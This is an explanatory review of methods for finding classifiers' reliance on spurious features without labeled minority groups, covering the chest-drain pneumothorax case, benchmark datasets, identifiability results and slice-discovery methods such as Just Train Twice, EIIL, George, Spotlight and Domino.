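# Detecting reliance on spurious features before deployment without labeled minority groups

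## Spurious features, minority groups and what a detector may see

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal if untreated. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so many images in hospital archives show both the disease and the tube. Image classifiers trained on these archives to detect pneumothorax have learned to recognize the tube. They score well on treated patients but miss many untreated ones. The drain is a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that correlates with the label in the available data but is not part of what the task should measure. Researchers have developed many ways to look for such features before deployment. The problem is harder when nobody has labeled the cases where relying on the feature leads to errors.

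Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) documented the drain case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network already trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and noticed that the pneumothorax cases it missed often had no drain. The radiologist then labeled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without them (guessing gives 0.5). Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients with drains, who needed the classifier least.

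Newer models show the same pattern, though less consistently. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn by matching images to text, and five did better on pneumothorax with drains than without. The exception, CXR-CLIP, could barely do the task, and on another dataset it ranked pneumothorax cases no better than chance. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained a simple classifier on top of one of the six, MedCLIP, and measured a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812.

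A gap like this suggests, but does not prove, that a model uses the drain. Patients with and without drains might differ in other ways, such as how far the lung has collapsed. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* makes that explanation unlikely. It grouped patients from a separate clinical cohort by pneumothorax size, and a classifier of the same family did poorly at every size when there was no drain and notably better when there was one. Other differences could still explain the gap, and ruling them out would require changing the drain while leaving the rest of the image alone.

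### Terms and a worked example

A model relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and everything relevant to the task stays the same. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a given model relies on. The data and the task determine whether a feature is spurious, but a spurious feature can be a shortcut for one network and not for another trained on the same X-rays.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task and can't be determined from the images alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with photographs of birds. The lake in the background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to sort the same photographs by habitat, the lake is relevant and the bird is spurious. The survey also distinguishes correlations that hold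 in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, from those that sampling creates, as when only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature. The correlation between chest drains and collapsed lungs seems to be of the first kind. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a larger sample of ordinary hospital records would not remove the correlation.

A group is the set of examples that share both a class label and a value of the spurious feature. Two diagnoses and two drain states give four groups. In a minority group the usual pairing breaks down, so that a shortcut gives the wrong answer: here, pneumothorax without a drain, and a drain without pneumothorax. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Writing $g$ for a group, $f(x)$ for the model's prediction and $y$ for the correct label, it is

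$$\min_{g}\ \Pr\big[f(x) = y \mid g\big].$$

Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the data, so it can hide a shortcut. Suppose 95% of test images follow the usual pairing of label and spurious feature, and the model classifies 99% of them correctly. The other 5% break the pairing, and the model classifies 40% of those correctly. Average accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40% = 96.05%, while worst-group accuracy is 40% if the model is equally accurate in each minority group. A model that ignored the spurious feature and scored 95% in every group would have lower average accuracy, although it is plainly the better one to deploy. If half the cases in a new population break the pairing, the first model's average accuracy falls to 69.5% even though the model has not changed.

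With the same numbers, the model makes 395 mistakes in a test set of 10,000 images, and 300 of them fall in the 5% of images that break the pairing. This can help a detector, because mistakes are concentrated where the shortcut misleads the model even when nobody has labeled those images.

### Three datasets with known groups

Researchers develop and score detection methods mostly on datasets where the spurious feature is known. The table gives the make-up of the training sets for three datasets that are used very often.

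| Dataset | Training examples | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | landbird on land 3,498 (73.0%); landbird on water 184 (3.8%); waterbird on land 56 (1.2%); waterbird on water 1,057 (22.0%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | non-blond woman 71,629 (44.0%); non-blond man 66,874 (41.1%); blond woman 22,880 (14.1%); blond man 1,387 (0.9%) |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | non-toxic, no identity 148,186 (55.1%); non-toxic, identity 90,337 (33.6%); toxic, no identity 12,731 (4.7%); toxic, identity 17,784 (6.6%) |

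Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds are ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. Nobody had to label the groups, because the way each image was made determines its group. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group, which is close to the worked example above.

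Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation set (1,199 images) and the test set (5,794) to measure the rare groups accurately. When they report an average, they weight the groups by their shares of the training set. A detector run on the Waterbirds validation set therefore gets data in which half of the examples break the pairing of bird and background, and real validation data would seldom contain so many.

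CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Both come from attribute annotations distributed with the images. About 94% of the blond people are women, but the non-blond people are split almost evenly between men and women, so nearly all the errors caused by relying on gender are on blond men.

For CivilComments the task is to flag toxic online comments, and the worry is that a model will treat the mere mention of, say, Muslims or gay people as a sign of toxicity. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released nearly two million comments rated for toxicity, 450,000 of them also annotated by crowdworkers for the identities they mention. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions,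 contains the version in the table. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment for toxicity, and a majority vote decided both the toxicity label and the identity labels. *WILDS* tracks eight identities, which with two labels makes 16 groups. They overlap, since a comment can mention several identities, and many comments mention none. The table uses a coarser division into any mention or no mention. (Some papers use other cuts of the data, so scores on "CivilComments" are not always comparable.)

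Comments that mention an identity are toxic about 16% of the time, compared with about 8% for other comments. This correlation is much weaker than the one in Waterbirds. A minority group can also be large. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity make up a third of the training data, yet these are the comments that the shortcut misclassifies. A low worst-group score does not always indicate a shortcut. The standard model in *WILDS* scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst group, but it was weak on toxic comments generally, which are rare. Rebalancing toxic and non-toxic comments, without reference to identity, raised the worst-group score to 69.2%.

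### Four levels of information

How hard it is to find a shortcut depends on which labels the detector has to work with.

1. Group labels on all data. Every example comes with its class and its group, and finding a shortcut is a matter of counting errors group by group.
2. Group labels on a validation set only. The training data carry class labels, and a smaller held-out set also carries group labels.
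3. Class labels only. One can tell which predictions are wrong, but not what the wrong ones have in common.
4. Inputs only. An example would be a batch of X-rays from a new hospital, without diagnoses. One can run the model on them, or alter them and run it again, but there are no errors to count.

Much of the research here concerns repairing models, but many repair methods contain a detector, and it is easy to misjudge how much information that detector uses. Just Train Twice, one of the methods benchmarked in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023), trains a first model, treats the training examples that model gets wrong as the minority group, and trains a second model with those examples repeated. These steps use no group labels. But somebody has to choose how long to train the first model and how often to repeat the examples, usually by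 worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore lists Just Train Twice and three other well-known methods under validation-group supervision, separately from unsupervised methods.

It is unclear how much those validation labels help. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which worst-group accuracy dropped by more than 20% when researchers chose models by average validation accuracy instead. In the paper's own experiments, with over 10,000 trained models, choosing by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2% on average. Group labels can also be too few to help. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes some erratic results to validation sets with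 two examples per minority group, where a group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

Some methods need only class labels at every stage. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) sorts validation examples by their true label and by the prediction of a classifier known to be biased, then uses the examples where the two disagree as a proxy for the minority groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) applies a fixed perturbation to each training input after training and checks whether the prediction flips. Predictions flip far more often for examples that don't follow the spurious correlation, because the network has fitted them individually, while the examples that follow it share one robust rule.

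Waterbirds results at this level need careful interpretation. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.3% worst-group accuracy there without group labels on the validation set, against 90.9% with them, and limits the conclusion to cases where the validation data resemble the test data. Waterbirds meets this condition because both sets were balanced by design using group labels, and removing the labels from the validation set does not undo that balancing.

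### Unmarked or missing

"No labeled minority groups" covers two situations that require different methods. The data may contain unlabeled minority examples, or it may contain no minority examples at all.

The X-ray archives are mostly in the first situation. The hand-made drain labels that Pedersen and colleagues used for CXR14 cover only patients with pneumothorax. For everyone else they relied on labels from a network, and when they checked five of the images, three that the network had marked as having no drain did have one. Five images are too few to estimate the error rate well, but they show that some people have a drain and no pneumothorax, and that the labels miss some of them. CheXpert, another large archive, has no drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to borrow labels for a subset, train a drain detector on them, and discard every image the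 detector was unsure about.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) deliberately creates the second situation, in which the minority examples are missing. Its training set has 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, 576 with both pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. A classifier that looked only for the drain would score 100% on these images and on any others chosen the same way, so it would make no errors that could reveal the shortcut. Some definitions exclude this case. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, and its example is an attribute that appears in more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. For detection this seems right, since a perfect correlation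 is the most dangerous kind. If minority examples are present but unlabeled, a detector may be able to find the shortcut from the model's mistakes, but if they are missing, it needs something from outside the data, such as edited images or a person who knows that drains treat pneumothorax.

### Why not label the groups first, or wait

Waiting until a model is in use is a poor way to find out whether it relies on spurious features. Inputs then usually arrive without labels, so a patient whose pneumothorax the model misses is recorded as healthy and goes untreated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve such a classifier on its overall score alone.

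Labeling the groups beforehand raises a different problem, since one has to know what to label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a list of subgroups drawn up in advance is limited by its author's understanding, and that a new treatment can make it obsolete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that sorting patients by attributes in hospital records misses any failure that depends on something the records leave out, such as a quirk of how the image was taken. Labeling every possible feature is not feasible either, because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. With two classes, five features give 64 groups and twenty give about two million, more than the number of photographs in CelebA.

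## What the data alone cannot settle

No algorithm can work out which features are spurious from inputs and class labels alone, so these data can't make up for features that people were unable to label in advance. The same dataset can arise in two ways, with a different feature spurious in each, and an algorithm given only the dataset cannot determine which way it arose.

### Two origins for one dataset

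Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, constructed an example from images of handwritten digits. Each image shows a 0 or a 1 in red or green and has one of two labels. One shape and one color usually go with each label. Out of 10,000 images, the expected numbers that follow or break these pairings are:

| | Color matches label | Color does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches label | 6,375 | 1,125 |
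| Shape does not match | 2,125 | 375 |

These counts could arise if the label records the digit's shape, with 25% of labels flipped at random, and someone then colors the images so that color matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In that case, the task is to read the digit, and color is spurious.

But the label could instead record the color, with 15% of labels flipped. Someone then picks a digit to match each label, and succeeds 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Now the task is to recognize the color, and shape is spurious. The share of images in which both features match is the same either way:

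$$\underbrace{0.75\times\frac{0.8+0.9}{2}}_{\text{label records shape}}=0.6375=\underbrace{0.85\times\frac{0.8+0.7}{2}}_{\text{label records color}}$$

The other three cells agree as well. A detection procedure's output depends only on the data and perhaps some random numbers. So if it names color as the spurious feature with probability $p$ when the labels record shape, it wrongly names color with the same probability when they record color. A larger sample only gives more precise estimates of the same four proportions.

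Shape and color point to different labels in 32.5% of the images, so one can run a model on those images to see which feature it follows. The data cannot settle whether the model should follow that feature.

Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested several methods on images where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. An environment here means a part of the data gathered under its own conditions, such as one of the two halves.

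| Method | Knows the environments | Accuracy when shape is intended | Accuracy when color is intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that support the same predictor in every environment, did well on both datasets. EIIL infers the environments from the behavior of a first, ordinary model, assuming that this model relies on the spurious feature. Just Train Twice depends on the same assumption. In both datasets an ordinary model relies mostly on color, because color matches more of the labels, so EIIL succeeds when color is spurious and fails when it isn't.

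### The general result and what gets around it

Lin and colleagues define the intended features as the direct causes of the label, since the relation between a label and its direct causes stays the same when other things change. They prove that the digit example is typical. Under a mild condition, any joint distribution of inputs and labels that arises from several environments can also be generated by another process with different intended features, at least some of which were spurious in the original process.

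To get around this, they add an auxiliary variable $Z$, something recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method uses $Z$ to split the data into environments. It looks for the split that makes a shared predictor do worst compared with predictors fitted to each environment separately, and for the features that keep this gap small. Write $X_v$ for the intended features, $X_s^k$ for a spurious feature, $\rho(Z)$ for a split based on $Z$, and $H(Y\mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known. There are two conditions:

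$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every split }\rho,$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for each }X_s^k\text{ and some split }\rho.$$

In words, $Z$ must add no information about the label once the intended features are known, and how well each spurious feature predicts the label must vary with $Z$, which exposes that feature. When the digit labels are based on shape, the half of the data an image came from meets both conditions. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in each half, while color does so 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other.

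If both conditions hold, along with some further assumptions (for example, that each feature carries information about the label that the others lack), the method selects exactly the intended features. Both conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, the method can drop an intended feature, and if the second fails, it can keep a spurious one. The proof covers choosing among separate features and, in an extension, linear combinations of them, but not a deep network that learns its own features from pixels.

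The labeled examples alone aren't enough to construct a suitable $Z$. Lin and colleagues show that the first condition fails if the split can depend freely on the label, or if each example gets its own independently chosen weight, as in EIIL. The extra information also has to be of the right kind. For chest X-rays, the hospital might work if hospitals differ in how often patients already have a drain when they are imaged, but not if they also differ in how they diagnose the same lung. In an experiment on CelebA, where the task was to recognize smiling and the spurious feature was gender, worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with standard training. It stayed at 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute, such as whether the person wears glasses, and rose to 67.3% with seven. A method given gender labels reached 75.0%.

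Later work has replaced the auxiliary variable with other assumptions. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove the same impossibility for graphs such as molecules. They then assume that the feature more strongly correlated with the label, whether intended or spurious, is the same in every environment, and write that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. This assumption alone doesn't seem to resolve it, because color is the stronger feature in both halves of the digit data whichever feature is intended. One would also have to know whether the stronger feature is the spurious one. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) makes an assumption of this kind. It proves that if the spurious feature is strong enough, minority examples lie closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own.

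Another candidate is the order in which a network learns. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a task where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third, spurious input agrees with the label on nearly every example. They prove that a small network trained in the usual way learns the spurious input first. As the number of inputs grows and the minority share shrinks toward zero, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This supports Just Train Twice's assumption when the spurious feature is simpler than the intended one, but it is no reason to think that whatever a network learns first is spurious.

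Even environment labels may not be enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows for a linear model that if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data identifies the intended ones. Ten X-ray archives from hospitals that all insert drains at the same stage would then be no better than one. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also relies on differences between environments, and *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) needs auxiliary labels as well. Zhou and colleagues also show that, if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume, an exhaustive search could recover the intended feature from some datasets, but no fast algorithm could.

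### When two features never disagree

Unlike in the digit example, it is impossible to see which feature a model follows if the two features agree on every available example. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of cows that are always on grass and camels that are always on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the ground make the same predictions on all such photographs, and therefore the same errors if some labels are wrong. As with the 1,152 chest X-rays described earlier, more examples from the same source don't help.

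A single photograph of a cow in a desert would be enough to distinguish the two classifiers. Lee and colleagues look for such images in an unlabeled collection from the population where the model will be used. They train several classifiers together to fit the training labels, while pushing their predictions on the unlabeled images toward statistical independence. A person then labels the images on which the classifiers disagree most, and the researchers keep the classifier that is most accurate on them. When the features were completely correlated, four such labels gave better results than two fine-tuning methods achieved with 128. But the unlabeled collection must contain some cows away from grass, and the person who supplies the labels still determines whether the chosen classifier relies on the animal or the ground.

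When positive examples are few, an irrelevant feature can take the same value in all of them by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates that the probability of this is $2^{1-n}$ for a yes-or-no feature and $n$ positive examples. With ten positives that is 1 in 512, so about 20 out of 10,000 such features would do so. With thirty positives, almost certainly none would. In a large dataset, then, perfect agreement usually has a cause, such as how people selected the examples.

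Under the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a spurious feature must add information about the label beyond what the intended feature provides in training, but not in deployment. Like the definition from Ye and colleagues, this excludes a feature that always agrees with the intended one, because such a feature adds no information in training. Applying the definition also requires deployment data, which a developer doesn't yet have.

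### Correlation and dependence

Treating every feature that correlates with the label as suspect does not remove the need for environments. Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar to show why in *Informativeness and Invariance*. The grammar generates short reviews from a food, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective.

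Suppose first that the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. The grammar produces praise of pizza and complaints about sushi with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and complaints about pizza and praise of sushi with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. If $\alpha=0.6$, 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive. The food correlates strongly with the sentiment, yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a review.

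The opposite can happen too. Suppose that "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" each make up half of the positive reviews, and that "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" each make up half of the negative ones. "Delicious" then appears in half of the reviews of either kind, and so does "wasn't". Neither correlates with sentiment, although changing either one reverses it. (LaBonte and Muthukumar's task has the same structure, with a label that depends on two inputs and correlates with neither alone.)

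This exact balance is rare. Let $\beta_+$ be the share of positive reviews that use "was" and $\beta_-$ the share of negative reviews that do. The verb phrase is uncorrelated with sentiment only if $\beta_+=\beta_-$, and the adjective only if $\beta_+=1-\beta_-$, so both are uncorrelated only when each share is one half. In real text almost every word correlates with the label to some extent, including the words that should. Eisenstein was responding to Gardner and colleagues, who argued that in language understanding all simple correlations between single features and labels are spurious. Eisenstein concludes that picking out the harmful ones requires domain knowledge, such as knowing that a film review's sentiment shouldn't depend on who acted in the film.

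The strength of a feature's correlation with the label also doesn't show whether the feature is spurious. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that superficial visual features were about as informative about the label as facial expressions in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of acted emotions. Wang and Culotta (2020) found in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* that the name of the actor Steven Seagal had a larger weight than the word "failure" in a simple classifier of film reviews. They had people mark words as spurious or genuine, then used 200 to 300 of these judgments to train a second classifier to sort the rest. This method needed few human judgments, but it still relied on people for domain knowledge.

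### Three separate questions

Research on shortcuts often conflates three questions whose answers can differ: whether a feature correlates with the label, whether the model relies on it, and whether that reliance is unwanted.

In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the odds that a pair is labeled a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains the word "never". Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that this doesn't show whether a model trained on MNLI uses the word. They edited out ten such features while keeping the meaning of the sentences, and measured how the predictions changed. The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. RoBERTa did not rely on features associated with contradiction that BERT used, although both had the same training data. In sentiment classification, the same method found features correlated with the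 labels but none that the model relied on. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired five target sounds with background sounds during training. Four of the pairings helped the classifier at test time, in a way consistent with a shortcut. In the fifth, dogs were paired with a ticking clock, and there was no evidence that the classifier used the clock to recognize dogs.

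The third question is a matter of judgment. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examines the reasons given in 287 papers for objecting to a correlation. The most common was failure to generalize to new data (44% of papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harm (28%) and the fact that a human wouldn't use the correlation (18%). A paper could be counted under several reasons, and only 4% used a causal definition. These reasons can conflict. The brightness of the night sky and the tides both depend on the moon, so a model could use one to predict the other quite reliably even though neither causes the other. A chest-drain shortcut might generalize well to other hospitals' archives and still harm untreated patients.

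### What each kind of detector assumes

Detection methods can help with the first two questions, but only with an added assumption about how a shortcut becomes visible. A person has to answer the third. Methods that group errors work only if the shortcut causes errors in held-out data and the examples misclassified because of it resemble one another. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* suggests that SpRAy, a method that clusters attribution maps, did poorly on complex datasets because the few minority examples may have been too varied to share a pattern.

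Editing images to test whether a model relies on a feature requires being able to change that feature separately from others. A well-known test of whether image classifiers rely on texture or shape puts one object's texture on another, such as a chair's texture on a boat. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), this also transferred color and parts of the first object's outline, so a changed prediction may not be due to texture.

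| Approach | Added assumption | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping errors into slices | The shortcut causes errors in held-out data, and those errors look alike | Every cow in the held-out data stands on grass |
| Describing failures in words | Someone, or a language model, can name the feature | A faint scanner artifact for which there is no common word |
| Attribution maps over the input | The feature occupies a particular part of the input | Overall image brightness |
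| Internal features | The feature has its own place in the network's activations | The network mixes the spurious and intended features together |
| Editing inputs | One can change the feature and leave everything relevant alone | New texture also brings new color and outlines |

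## Grouping a model's errors into slices

The simplest way to look for an unlabeled minority group is to treat the model's errors as the group, since a model that relies on a shortcut makes errors more often on minority examples. But those errors are usually mixed with a larger number of errors with other causes.

Suppose a validation set contains 2,000 images and 20 of them belong to a minority group. The model gets 60% of those 20 wrong, and 3% of the other 1,980. The minority group's share of all errors is then

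$$\frac{20\times 0.60}{20\times 0.60+1980\times 0.03}=\frac{12}{71.4}\approx 17\%.$$

So a group that makes up 1% of the images makes up 17% of the errors. Even so, someone who looks at 20 errors chosen at random will see only three or four images from the group, and could easily miss what they have in common. A slice is a subset of the data that shares a describable property, such as "X-rays without a drain". Slice discovery methods search for slices on which the model does badly, without starting from a list of candidates.

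### Using the errors as they are

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) repeats the misclassified examples in a second round of training, so nobody has to find out what they have in common. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues afterwards used group labels to check which groups the errors came from. The last column below multiplies each group's share of the Waterbirds training set by its reported over-representation among the errors.

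| Group | Share of training set | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | about 1% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | about 27% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | about 19% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | about 53% |

The errors included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But more than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model missed these because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. In the other datasets they examined, the worst group made up 9.4% of the errors in CelebA, 7.8% in CivilComments and 2.2% in MNLI, all lower than the 17% in the example above.

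A mixed set of errors does little harm if the aim is only to retrain the model. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. Mixing matters more for detection, because a person has to look at the errors and work out which feature caused them.

The method also depends on stopping the first model's training early. A network that trains for long enough fits almost every training example, including the exceptions, leaving almost no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data and worse outside that range.

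EIIL, the method that infers environments, has more in common with Just Train Twice than its description suggests. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from an ordinary model, the reference model, and look for the division of the training data into two environments that most violates the condition

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid \Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid \Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\quad\text{for every }h,$$

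where $\Phi(x)$ is what the reference model computes from the input $x$, $y$ is the label, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the environments. The condition says that a given output goes with the same mix of labels in both. EIIL gives each example an adjustable probability of belonging to each environment. It then adjusts these probabilities to increase a penalty that invariant risk minimization would normally decrease.

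Suppose the reference model looks only at the background of the Waterbirds images and outputs either "water" or "land". EIIL can put the 4,555 training images whose background matches the bird in one environment and the 240 mismatched images in the other. Among images with the output "water", every bird in the first environment is a waterbird and every bird in the second is a landbird. Creager and colleagues prove that no other division violates the condition more, provided the reference model relies only on the spurious feature. The smaller environment contains exactly the images that the reference model gets wrong, and Just Train Twice would collect the same set. The proof doesn't cover reference models that use a mixture of bird and background, although the inferred environments still helped on Waterbirds.

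### Clustering by class

Telling one kind of error from another requires more information than whether each prediction was right. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes in the layer just before its final decision. The paper's method, George, compresses these activations to fewer dimensions and then divides each class into clusters. In a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, for example, benign lesions photographed next to a brightly colored patch had activations clearly separate from those of other benign lesions, although the dataset had no labels for the patches. One can then measure accuracy on each cluster as if it were a labeled group.

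Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and small clusters are frequently the ones on which the model does badly. George therefore divides the data into more clusters than a standard criterion would give, then filters out those that seem to be artifacts of the division.

A hidden group on which a model is less accurate should be visible in the model's activations, because the prediction depends only on them. If two groups within a class had the same distribution of activations, the model would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the distributions differ, and a larger gap implies a larger difference.

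This is correct, but the separation it guarantees may not help clustering. Suppose the 2,000 images in the example all belong to one class. Then 60% of the minority group and 3% of the rest have activations that lead to a wrong prediction, which is a considerable separation. But the images with those activations are just the 71 errors, with the 12 from the minority group still mixed in. Clustering improves on the raw errors only if the activations also reflect why the model misclassified the images. This seems likely when the model relies on a shortcut, since it must then represent the spurious feature somehow, but the accuracy gap alone doesn't establish it.

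### Searching for regions of high loss

George divides up all of the data, including the large parts where nothing is wrong, and it can't form a cluster that spans two classes. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search directly for a region of the activation space where the loss, a measure of how wrong each prediction is, is high on average. Writing $x_i$ for the activations of example $i$ and $\ell_i$ for its loss, the method chooses a center $\mu$ and a width, set by $\tau$, to solve

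$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \sum_i\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i k_i\ge S,\qquad k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\big).$$

An example's weight is 1 at the center and falls to 0 with distance. The minimum total weight $S$ keeps the spotlight from shrinking to the single worst prediction. To find more regions, the method reduces the loss of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

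d'Eon and colleagues set $S$ to 2% of the data for images, because smaller spotlights showed no common theme. In the running example that is 40 images, twice the size of the minority group. Even a perfectly placed spotlight would have to include about 20 other images, and its error rate would be around 32% rather than 60%. That still stands out against an overall rate of 3.6%, but a group of five images would be much harder to see.

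The regions Spotlight found suggest that most weaknesses are not shortcuts. For a model that predicts gender from faces, they included faces in profile, young children and faces in shadow. For a model trained to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews in English, one region consisted of Spanish reviews, which the model consistently classified as negative. These weaknesses are useful to know about before deployment, but the inputs are hard or unfamiliar, and nothing about them points to a spurious feature. D'Eon and colleagues describe their chest X-ray results as more ambiguous.

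### Domino's mixture model

Spotlight summarizes each example's error as a single number, the loss, so it may not distinguish a missed disease from a false alarm. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the true label and the prediction separately. It also replaces the model's own activations with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input, from a different network. For photographs, this network is CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. These embeddings are meant to place images that a person would describe in similar words close together. Because images and texts share the same space, Domino can also attach a phrase to each slice. For X-rays, which CLIP probably represents poorly, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on pairs of images and radiologists' reports.

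Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the validation set as if each example came from one of several hidden slices. Slice $j$ has a share $\pi_j$ of the data and a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings with mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$. It also has a probability $a_j(y)$ for each true label $y$ and a probability $b_j(\hat y)$ for each prediction $\hat y$. The fit maximizes the log-likelihood

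$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{25}\pi_j\;\mathcal N(z_i\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;a_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\;b_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$ and $\gamma$ controls how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. Within a slice, the formula treats label and prediction as unrelated. A slice that mixed correct positives with correct negatives would therefore fit badly, because the formula would expect half of its examples to be errors. This pushes each slice toward one kind of outcome, such as sick patients whom the model calls healthy.

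Maximizing this expression directly is awkward because nobody knows which slice each example belongs to. Expectation-maximization gets around this by alternating between two steps. Given the current slices, it computes the probability that each example belongs to each slice,

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,a_j(y_i)^\gamma\,b_j(\hat y_i)^\gamma}{\sum_l \pi_l\,\mathcal N(z_i\mid\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,a_l(y_i)^\gamma\,b_l(\hat y_i)^\gamma}.$$

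It then re-estimates every slice, treating these probabilities as fractional memberships. The mean $\mu_j$ becomes the weighted average embedding, $a_j(y)$ becomes the weighted share of examples with label $y$, and so on. The two steps repeat until the procedure converges, and neither lowers the log-likelihood.

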